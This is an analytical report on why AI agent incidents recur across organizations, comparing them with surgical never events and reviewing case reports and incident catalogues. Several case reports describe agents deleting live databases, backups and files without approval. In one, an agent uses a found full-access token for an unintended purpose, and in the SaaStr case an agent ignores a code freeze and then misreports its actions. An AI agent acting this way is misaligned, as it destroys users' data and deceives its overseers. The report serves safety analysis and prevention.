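# Why the same AI agent incidents keep recurring across organizations

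## What it means for an incident to recur, and why surgery is the comparison

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. The tools can be a command line, a mailbox, a web browser or a payment account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run servers, and agents doing this work have deleted live databases and published private files. An agent incident is an event in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or helped an attacker. Many of these incidents closely resemble one another, even though they happened at unconnected companies and the first cases had been in the news. Hospitals have had the same problem for longer. Surgeons still sometimes operate on the wrong body part or leave objects inside patients, more than twenty years after American safety experts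 put such errors on a national list of events that should never happen.

In an invented example of an agent incident, the manager of a veterinary clinic asks a coding agent to repair the search box on the clinic's booking page. The agent finds the fault, edits two lines and runs the project's automatic tests to check the repair, as a careful programmer would. Before each run, the test program empties the appointment table and fills it with made-up entries. Tests normally use a separate scratch database, but whoever set up the site gave these tests the address of the live one, so running them deletes the clinic's real appointments.

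A hazard is a feature of the surroundings that makes an ordinary action harmful. In this story, the hazard was the shared database, and the ordinary action was running the tests. The incident was also non-adversarial, meaning that there was no attacker and the agent was doing its assigned task. An attacker might get a similar result by prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows it. But Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered public reports of agent incidents and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that had caused real-world harm.

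### Three things called recurrence

A recurrence is a later incident with the same hazard and the same harmful step. People use the word for three situations. The clinic may lose its appointments again, because nobody separated the two databases or because somebody later rejoined them. An unrelated company with the same arrangement may lose its data. Or one model may take the same harmful step in different products, regardless of who built them.

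Each situation requires different evidence. The clinic's internal records would show whether it repeated its own mistake. Finding repeats between companies requires comparing public reports, as *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) did with three database deletions at the unconnected companies SaaStr (whose agent came from the software company Replit), DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Finding repeats across products requires an experiment. Wang and colleagues tested two models on ten rebuilt incidents, both in commercial coding products and in a plain program of their own. In one incident, both models made the same mistake every time in both settings, copying empty placeholders for files in cloud storage and then deleting the originals. They caused almost no harm in the other nine.

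How closely two incidents must match to count as a recurrence is partly a matter of choice. At DataTalks.Club, an agent worked from an out-of-date record of the company's servers. At PocketOS, an agent found an access token with far too many permissions in an unrelated file. These are different accidents at that level of detail, but they share a broader hazard, which is that the agent could reach a credential that could destroy live data. A sensible test is whether one fix would have prevented both, and keeping such credentials away from the agents would have.

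### Counts, exposure and rates

The number of incidents in a period depends on two things:

incidents = exposure × rate

Exposure is the number of operations, or of agent sessions, in which the incident could have happened. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by this denominator. Suppose companies run 20,000 agent sessions with access to a live database in one year, and 20 end in a deletion, a rate of 1 per 1,000. The next year vendors add a safeguard, agents become popular, and companies run 200,000 such sessions, of which 60 end in a deletion. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen to 0.3 per 1,000. Somebody who saw only the count would conclude that the safeguard had failed, when it may have prevented most of the deletions that would otherwise have happened. A falling count can mislead too, because a product's incidents will drop without any fix if customers abandon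 it after a scandal.

The real figures collected by Wang and colleagues have this problem. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold rise when scaled to a full year. If agent use grew more than sevenfold, and the same share of incidents became public in both years, agents became safer per session. The collection doesn't include the number of sessions, so nobody can tell from it whether this happened.

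For agents it helps to split the formula further, and to add that outsiders see only what somebody reports:

reported incidents = sessions × share of sessions with the hazard × chance of harm when the hazard is present × share of incidents reported

Separating the clinic's databases changes the second term. If a model notices the live address and stops, that changes the third term, which is the one experiments can measure. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents along with matched controls, copies of the test situation that lack only the suspected cause. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. Those percentages don't measure how common the hazard is in real companies.

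The last term, reporting, can mislead by itself. When Indiana first published figures on serious hospital errors, one large hospital system had 15 events and another had none. The physician Wachter (2011), asked about the figures by a journalist, distrusted the zero more than the 15, because a hospital that looks harder for errors or reports them more honestly will seem worse. Catalogues of AI incidents have gaps too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared two public databases, one with 20 incidents that had "agent" in the title and the other with 16, and found only six that appeared in both. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, add that people seldom report the safeguards that worked. They conclude that their 487 records cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or to determine whether any control works.

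Even a complete count may be useless at a single site. AHRQ PSNet's *Never Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety service, cites an estimate that a typical hospital has one wrong-site operation every 5 to 10 years. If such operations happen at random at that rate, a hospital that changes nothing still has a 55 to 74 percent chance of going three years without one. Three clean years after a new checklist are therefore weak evidence that the checklist works. Much stronger evidence requires comparing many sites, or comparing situations that differ only in whether the fix was applied.

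### Never events and barriers

Never events are serious patient-safety incidents that an official list describes as preventable, such as surgery on the wrong body part. Ken Kizer, then head of the National Quality Forum, a US body that sets standards for measuring health care, introduced the term in 2001. The Forum soon judged it too harsh and chose "serious reportable events" instead, according to the trade report *State systems for 'serious reportable events' will require reporting, analysis* (December 2001). The first list came out in 2002 and had 27 events. To be listed, an event had to be unambiguous, serious and "usually preventable", a phrase the Forum chose because health care is too complex to avoid every case. Recurrence was a concern from the start, and one hospital's medical director wrote to the Forum in support of preventing repeats "either in the same or other institution".

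The American wording has stayed cautious. The National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives "largely preventable" as the criterion for its newest list of 28 events. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, will adopt that list in January 2027. The surgeon Jacobs (2026) explains in *New Sentinel Event Reporting System Advances Surgical Learning, Practice Improvement* that wrong-site surgery and items left inside patients now count whatever the outcome, and in outpatient clinics as well as hospitals. This broader counting alone may well increase the number of reported events.

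England's first list, in 2009, had eight types of event and also described them as "largely preventable". In March 2015 NHS England, which runs the public health service there, went further and changed this to "wholly preventable" in its *Revised Never Events Policy and Framework* (2015). The revision also put more weight on barriers, the parts of a system that stop an error from becoming harm. The list shrank from 25 events to 14, partly because *The Never Events List 2015/16* (2015) left out events that did not fit the new definition. *The never ending story of never events in the NHS*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing, quotes official guidance from 2021 that went back to "largely".

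England's never events policy requires every listed event to be wholly preventable. If strong barriers exist and hospitals have installed them, each new case means that a strong barrier failed. England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) examined ten of its own investigations in *Never events* and concluded that the barriers in these cases were neither strong nor systemic, so the events were not wholly preventable. Much of the surgical record is therefore evidence about weak barriers, and it doesn't show that strong ones do not work. When NHS England later consulted on the policy, two thirds of respondents called it unfit for purpose. The preferred replacement, in NHS England's *Never Events framework*, no longer requires every listed event to be wholly preventable. The old policy stays in force until the new one is ready.

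### Strong and weak safety measures

Safety engineers rank measures by presumed strength in a hierarchy of controls. The usual version has five levels and comes from *Hierarchy of Controls*, by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

| Level, strongest first | Hospital example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Wards stop stocking concentrated potassium | The agent's computer holds no password for the live database |
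| Substitution: use something safer | One standard pump replaces a mix of older devices | The tests run on a temporary database |
| Engineering controls: build in a separation from the hazard | A syringe connector fits only the right line | The agent's database account cannot delete tables |
| Administrative controls: rely on someone following a rule | Nurses train to recognize sepsis | The agent has an instruction to leave the live site alone |
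| Personal protective equipment: shield whoever meets the hazard | Staff wear gloves and masks | A backup sits where the agent cannot reach it |

The hierarchy of controls fits software less well at its lowest level, protective equipment, because nothing in software corresponds exactly to gloves. A backup comes closest, since it doesn't prevent a mistake but does reduce the damage. An instruction to an agent is an administrative control, though it may look like part of the software, because it works only if the model follows it.

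Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, trace the ranking to the assumptions that incidents come from exposure to hazards, that people are fallible, and that stronger measures are harder to introduce. They doubt that the ranking suits hospitals.

A forcing function is a design that makes the wrong action impossible, or blocks it until someone meets a condition. The syringe connector is one, and so is prescribing software that holds a prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, an example from the hospitals that Liberati and colleagues studied. For an agent, the equivalent would be a delete command that waits for a person's approval.

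A product's default configuration is the settings it has if nobody changes them. It matters because a forcing function that customers must switch on protects only those who do. NIOSH similarly says that the most effective engineering controls for machinery are part of the original design and that users cannot tamper with them.

A shared registry is a catalogue of incidents or known flaws that many organizations can read. Used alone, it is a kind of administrative control, not a barrier, because an entry about shared databases helps the veterinary clinic only if someone there reads it and changes the test settings.

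### Why surgery, and where the comparison may fail

Wrong-site surgery is a useful comparison because ignorance cannot explain why it recurs. Everyone agrees that it is an error, and the advice on avoiding it is old and public. Kizer, quoted by Wachter, said of it that "never really means never". England still recorded 403 never events in the year to March 2026, according to V2 Radio's *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal among 403 'never' mistakes* (2026). Surgery takes place at thousands of separate sites, and most see the error so rarely that they can learn about it only from cases elsewhere. A company that gives an agent access to its database is in a similar position to a small hospital. It may never have had a deletion, so it has to learn from deletions at other companies.

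The comparison is weakest on how fixes spread. A software vendor can change every copy of a product at once. Kaya and colleagues report that after the PocketOS deletion, the company's hosting provider changed its service so that deletions take effect only after a delay. Such a change can protect customers who have never heard of PocketOS. No one can change every hospital at once. When England issued national standards for invasive procedures in 2015, each hospital had to write its own local version, and HSIB found that this let safety-critical steps vary around the country. Agent incidents could therefore turn out to be much easier to stop than surgical ones. But a vendor can spread a bad default to every customer as quickly as a good one, and it can change only what it controls. In the clinic's case, the hazard was a line in the clinic's own settings, which the agent's maker had never seen.

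Exposure also differs. A country's surgeons do not perform seven times as many operations from one year to the next, so surgical incident counts stay closer to rates than agent incident counts do, even though the surgical definitions have changed. Agent incidents have one advantage for researchers, who can rebuild an incident offline and rerun it without the suspected cause, which they cannot do with a patient.

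### Why known failures might repeat

There are six candidate explanations, and several may hold at once.

1. The hazard stays in place elsewhere. One company separates its databases after an accident, and every other company's databases remain as they were. Newer models would then help only so far. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, and differences between models 2 percent.

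2. Fixes stay local. The organization that had the accident finds a good remedy, and nobody carries it further. In that case repeats should turn up mostly at new sites and seldom at the old one.

3. Fixes are weak. Of 42 safety measures that the hospital teams studied by Liberati and colleagues planned, 35 were administrative. If weak fixes are the trouble, the same organization should have the same incident again after it has responded.

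4. Reports omit the mechanism. Public accounts of agent incidents seldom include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step, as Wang and colleagues found, so a reader may not recognize the same hazard at home. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) raises a similar complaint about medical AI: ordinary patient-safety reports have no proper place for a system's inputs, outputs or version. The remedy it proposes is modelled on the meetings at which surgeons reconstruct a case that went wrong.

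5. Exposure grows. More sessions produce more incidents at the same rate, or even at a lower one. This would be no failure of learning at all, and it is the explanation that a bare count can never exclude.

6. Organizations reward speed over checking. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that people often knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act, in part because managers see safety work as a cost and a delay. If that is right, better reports will achieve little by themselves, and the measures most likely to help are those that work even when everyone is in a hurry.

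## Case reports of agents destroying live data

Public accounts of five deletions between July 2025 and September 2026 are detailed enough to show how each one happened. None involved an attacker, and each agent was doing a routine job. The best accounts come from the people who lost the data and the companies that hosted it. Press reports sometimes contradict these accounts, and one widely repeated story from October 2026 probably didn't involve an agent.

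### SaaStr, July 2025

SaaStr was using Replit's coding agent to work on an application during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. But the agent's development work used the same database as the live site, and it had the credentials for that database. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database and then misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

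The freeze was only an administrative control. Wang and colleagues add that the agent's task seemed to need a database change, so the freeze conflicted with the task.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) is an account by Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything listed there.

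Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started building a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the state file to the new computer so the agcould compare the duplicates with the originals.

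The agent unpacked the old file, which listed the real course platform, and replaced the current one with it. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command removed the platform's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups disappeared too. He paid for faster support, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see from his account and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

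Grigorev teaches Terraform in his own courses, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain this incident. Afterwards he made several fixes, which protect only his own account. He moved the state file to shared storage, made backups outside Terraform's control, switched on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also set up a nightly test that restores a backup and checks that the copy works.

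### PocketOS, April 2026

Fortune (2026) covered the DataTalks.Club deletion on 18 March. On 24 April, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database. Its agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the service for testing changes.

The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. A single request deleted it without a confirmation step, which the founder says took nine seconds (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The safety rules PocketOS had written into the project's settings did not stop the request.

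Press accounts disagree about the credential. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an AWS key, but both companies directly involved describe a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offered.

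Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. The disagreement matters little for preventing a repeat, because in both accounts a customer who wanted to manage domain names ended up with a token that could delete a database.

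Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to be lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and it had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

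Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its web dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway added the same delay to that API after the incident.

Crane also published what is described in the post as a confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because models write such explanations afterwards, when asked, and the SaaStr agent's account of its own actions was wrong.

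### A personal website, July 2026

A developer asked Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website and connected it to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent could run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. It reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The fullest account, the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), takes its title from that message.

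The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all past changes in a scratch copy called a "shadow" database. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool empties this copy at the start of every run, without asking. Prisma normally creates the copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that. Somebody then has to type in an address, and the agent gave the address of the live database.

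According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables themselves were lost because the project's record of past changes was too old to include them. Backups saved part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest.

The command that did this, "prisma migrate diff", sounds harmless because a diff is a comparison. Madden notes that Prisma's documentation warned against using the live database's address for the shadow database. That warning could help only someone who had read it and remembered it when filling in the address.

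### 48,000 files, September 2026

In the last of the five cases, Claude Code destroyed files on a developer's computer. It was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and part of the job was to rebuild a test environment. The setup contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case in the live project.

The agent wrote its own cleanup script, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 files were lost in 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores the earlier versions a programmer would normally restore. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled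 Windows junctions* reports that this history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

This is the least secure of the five cases. It rests on one Reddit post, which had already disappeared when TechRadar wrote about it.

### What is the same and what differs

| Case | Task | Hazard | Harmful step | Loss and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Work on an application during a code freeze | Development work and the live site shared a database | Commands that deleted the database | Live database deleted, as Replit's chief executive confirmed |
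| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Remove duplicates left by a website move | An old state file listed the live platform | "terraform destroy" | Platform and visible snapshots lost; AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | A token for the whole account lay in an unrelated file | One request to delete a volume | Database lost and backups apparently lost; Railway recovered the data by 27 April |
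| Personal website, July 2026 | Rework pages and repair the database's structure | The agent had the live address, and Prisma empties its scratch database without asking | Giving the live address as the scratch one | 22 tables reset; partial backups, the rest mostly recovered or rebuilt |
| Options software, September 2026 | Rebuild a test environment | Junctions led to live files | A cleanup script that followed them | 48,218 files deleted and the Git history damaged beyond recovery |

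In all five cases, the agent could reach live data and could delete it without a person's approval. SaaStr and PocketOS had rules, but these didn't force the agent to wait for approval. Grigorev was watching, but the deletion would go ahead unless he stepped in, and he saw no reason to.

In the DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and options software cases, the same deletion could reach the backups. The developer of the personal website still had backups, but they were incomplete. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered their data from copies that their hosting companies kept where the customers, and therefore the agents, couldn't see them, and neither customer had known the copies existed.

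The agents made quite different mistakes. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent meant to delete something but deleted the wrong thing. On the personal website, the agent was only trying to work out a change to the database's structure. The cleanup script had an ordinary bug of a kind people also write.

Keeping credentials for live systems away from the agent would have prevented the deletions at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and SaaStr, and on the personal website. It would not have helped with the options software, where the files were on the same computer as the agent and it needed no password to reach them.

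The SaaStr and personal website incidents are a closer match. In both, the agent was working on a live database when it should have had a disposable one. The incidents happened a year apart and involved agents from different companies. Madden mentions another case, in which an agent that was supposed to add one field to a database dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at the live system.

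### Repeats with other agents and other files

In a second series of incidents, agents deleted home folders. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a cleanup command from Claude Code that listed three project folders and then, by mistake, a tilde, which on a Mac stands for the user's entire home folder. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how another developer lost a 700 GB home folder the same month while testing a safeguard against deletion.

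Most of the well-known cases involve Anthropic's models, but users of other companies' agents describe similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked for help with an administrator login and then found the whole Supabase database empty. The agent said it had been trying to reset a password. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes the loss of about 240 GB with OpenAI's Codex, on a computer whose owner had redirected several standard Windows folders to a second drive. If the redirected folders were the cause, this accident was much like the one with the junctions.

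*Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* describes a programmer who lost a project folder and the files around it, then lost them again shortly afterwards. Cursor's support staff told the user to stop all agents in the project, then asked which of two products had been running. Without that answer, nobody could tell which product's agent had deleted the files. These reports are all individual complaints, so they are weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where both the customer and the host described the event.

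### The television season that an agent probably did not delete

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, about a month before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. The news site Omni stated the deletion as fact in its headline (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*), although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. Later that day Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed.

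TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and a failed backup. She first denied that an agent had "acted independently", which Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted didn't rule out AI altogether. On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

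TV4 commissioned the show, so it is not a neutral party, but its account came from a named source, while Aftonbladet's sources stayed anonymous. Some coverage still focused on the agent after the denial. On 15 October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* kept the agent in the headline and reported TV4's finding of human error further down.

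The story was easy to believe because by then several real cases looked just like it. Anyone counting incidents from headlines would have counted it as another recurrence. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open for each. The sources contradicted two records, including the television season, and another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model.

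The PocketOS coverage contains smaller errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor was only running Anthropic's model. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that the agent deleted all the backups, but Railway's off-site copies survived. Such errors matter because a reader who looks for AWS keys after hearing about PocketOS may leave a Railway token in place.

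### What a case report can establish

One good case report can show that a mechanism is possible. PocketOS, for example, showed that an agent can find a forgotten token and use it for something its owner never intended. A second report can show that a hazard has recurred, as the personal website case did a year after SaaStr.

Case reports cannot show how often agents destroy live data. People seldom write about an agent that noticed an address pointed to live data and stopped to ask, and a company that restores its data may publish nothing about the incident.

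The cause is uncertain even in the careful accounts. Fortune traced the DataTalks.Club deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev puts more weight on having let an agent run Terraform and never having fully tested the backups. The deletion also would not have happened as it did without the shared setup and the unpacked state file.

Most of the writers also have a stake in what gets blamed. Crane, whose customers were angry, blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab points out that the agent bypassed protections Railway had already built. Madden, in an article promoting a new version of Prisma, argues that such deletions are failures of tools, not agents. Each may be right about a condition that was necessary for the accident, but finding out which one made the difference takes an experiment with matched controls.

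## Catalogues of agent incidents and what their counts show

The case reports show that similar accidents have happened at unconnected companies, but five cases could be a coincidence. Several research groups have collected hundreds of agent incidents, which makes it possible to measure how often similar ones recur. The results depend heavily on what each group counted.

### What counts as one incident

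Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and froze the collection on 5 September 2026 with 487 records. Every record had to include a word-for-word quotation from a source they could open. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

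The registry covers more than accidents. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, and so does a flaw that a researcher reported before anyone exploited it. The registry therefore separates events by how they became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
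| Flaw disclosed so that the vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry's 92 failures with no attacker include some that involve autonomous machines with no generative AI and others in which a person acted on an AI's output. In 38 of the 92, a generative system itself took the action, and 34 of those did real harm. These 38 failures most closely resemble the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS.

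Wang and colleagues used a narrower definition. They counted an incident only if it was first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and the harm came from an action the agent chose. Of the 253 reports they checked, they dropped two that the sources contradicted and seven that they could not confirm. They then removed 45 verified events that did not fit the definition, such as failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, which left 199. Only 29 of these rest on news stories alone. The 76 records that needed a correction still described events that had happened.

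For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public bug reports on a code-sharing website, from 13 repositories for coding models and tools. Three language models screened the issues for safety failures by vote, and human readers then confirmed 547 of the 789 that passed. In one issue, a user had asked Claude Code to set up cloud servers for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

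Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical, with "critical" meaning immediate and irreversible harm. That is 60 percent of the reported failures, but the share among all failures is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a lost project than a clumsy edit. The tools' failure rate can't be calculated by dividing 547 by 16,586, which gives 3.3 percent, because 16,586 is the number of complaints, not the number of times people used the tools.

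### How much repetition there is

Wang and colleagues sorted their 199 incidents into 38 classes by setting, such as coding or payments, and by root cause. If every incident after the first in its class counts as a repeat, 161 of the 199, or 81 percent, are repeats. The five largest classes contain 101 incidents in total, and 14 classes contain only one each.

| Setting | Root cause | Incidents |
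|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Followed an instruction planted in what it read | 27 |
| Coding agents | Acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder | 21 |
| Vendors' own evaluations | Left the scope of its task | 21 |
| Add-on tools for agents | Used a tool that was malicious or had changed after approval | 17 |
| Workplace agents | Followed an instruction planted in what it read | 15 |

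The 81 percent overstates recurrence because the classes are broad. Ten settings and nine root causes allow only 90 combinations, so at least 109 of the 199 incidents would have counted as repeats no matter how different they were. The DataTalks.Club deletion is classed with other incidents in which a coding agent acted on the wrong target, but many of those would have needed a different fix.

The classes can also separate incidents that belong together. The SaaStr and personal website incidents shared a hazard, but they could easily end up in different classes, because the labeling guide gives violating a code freeze as its example of a broken instruction and deleting the wrong database as an example of a wrong target.

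Incidents look much less repetitive when they are sorted into finer categories. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from GitHub issues about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and grouped them into 24 families by technical mechanism. Counting the first episode in each family as new leaves only six repeats. A small collection tends to contain fewer repeats than a large one, and Yan picked cases for their detail. Still, each new batch of 30 issues added four or five families, so new mechanisms were still appearing.

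The share of true recurrences is probably between 20 and 81 percent. This range is a guess from two imperfect measures, because none of these catalogues sorts incidents by both hazard and harmful step. Al Hasan and Biswas provide better evidence that deletions keep happening. They found 134 issues in which an agent irreversibly destroyed code, data or system files without authorization. Most of these issues came from a few busy products, especially Claude Code. They show that users of one product keep having the same kind of accident, but they are weaker evidence that accidents repeat across products.

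### What researchers demonstrate and what happens in use

The 199 incidents collected by Wang and colleagues include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products on sale. Of these, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm in these incidents, with 32 cases, and the usual causes were acting on the wrong target (23) or taking a high-impact action that nothing checked or limited (21).

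Published research is skewed in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of AI-written code and found none about agents destroying files or data, although 134 of the issues they studied were about this. Ten papers covered copyright violation, compared with one issue. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker.

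Part of this contrast follows from how people find each kind of incident. Security researchers look for ways to attack a product, so the incidents they report involve attackers. Victims also notice some harms more easily than others. A company knows within minutes that its database has disappeared, but it may never find out that someone copied its files, because the originals are still there. Some demonstrated attacks may not have been used on real victims because vendors fixed the flaws in time. The two cases of prompt injection are therefore a minimum and don't show that the danger is small.

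The contrast still matters for recurrence because filters that look for planted instructions would have found nothing to block at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. A developer who learned about agent safety mainly from published attacks would be badly prepared for an ordinary test suite connected to a live database. They would be well prepared for attacks, but these rarely appear among the known cases of real harm.

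### Why 13 to 77 is not a rising rate

Non-adversarial incidents rose from 13 to 77, a factor of 7.1 when scaled to a full year, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Dividing 7.1 by the growth in agent sessions gives the change in the number of incidents per session. That rate rose by 42 percent if companies ran five times as many sessions in 2026, but fell by 29 percent if they ran ten times as many. Nobody has published the number of sessions, but other measures of agent use have grown substantially. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By June it had more than 5 million, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks agents' visible work on GitHub, attributed 136.1 million code contributions to agents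 as of late August and 225.8 million as of 1 December.

None of these numbers is the right denominator. A user may run one session a week or fifty, many sessions never touch anything whose loss would matter, and Amplifying counts different agents in different units.

The numerator also mixes incidents from real use with failures in tests. Of the 90 non-adversarial incidents in the two years, 62 caused harm in real use and one was a researcher's demonstration. The other 27 or so must come from AI companies' evaluations of their own models, because the only other category, attack campaigns described in threat reports, involves attackers by definition. A company that starts publishing its test failures raises the count even if its agents behave the same.

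In the most extreme case, if all 27 evaluation incidents became public in 2026, the other incidents would have risen from 13 to 50, a 4.6-fold increase when scaled to a full year. With five times as many sessions, incidents per session would then have fallen by 8 percent, rather than rising by 42 percent as they do when evaluation incidents are included. The choice of which incidents to include can therefore reverse the trend.

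The monthly figures from Al Hasan and Biswas are also hard to interpret. They counted 47 failure labels in June 2025, 100 in July, and between 99 and 182 a month from then until the study ended. One issue can carry several labels. More users, more complaints after the publicity about the SaaStr deletion that July, or worse behavior by the agents could each explain the jump. But labels for agents that lost track of earlier instructions or of the project's state fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models, which can take in more text at once, may explain this decline, but they could not check because issues seldom name the model version.

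### What the catalogues miss

An incident enters a catalogue only if somebody publishes it and somebody else finds it, so a few prolific publishers can shape the results. The registry has 336 records in which a generative system took the action, and one independent security research website supplied 75 of them. Of the 336 records, 24 percent involved real harm. The share rises to 31 percent without that website's records and to 40 percent without those from the ten largest sources.

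Searches also miss incidents that are already public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gathered 695 incidents from two general AI databases, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. A check of 280 of the 2,775 entries the search left out found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of the relevant entries in those two databases.

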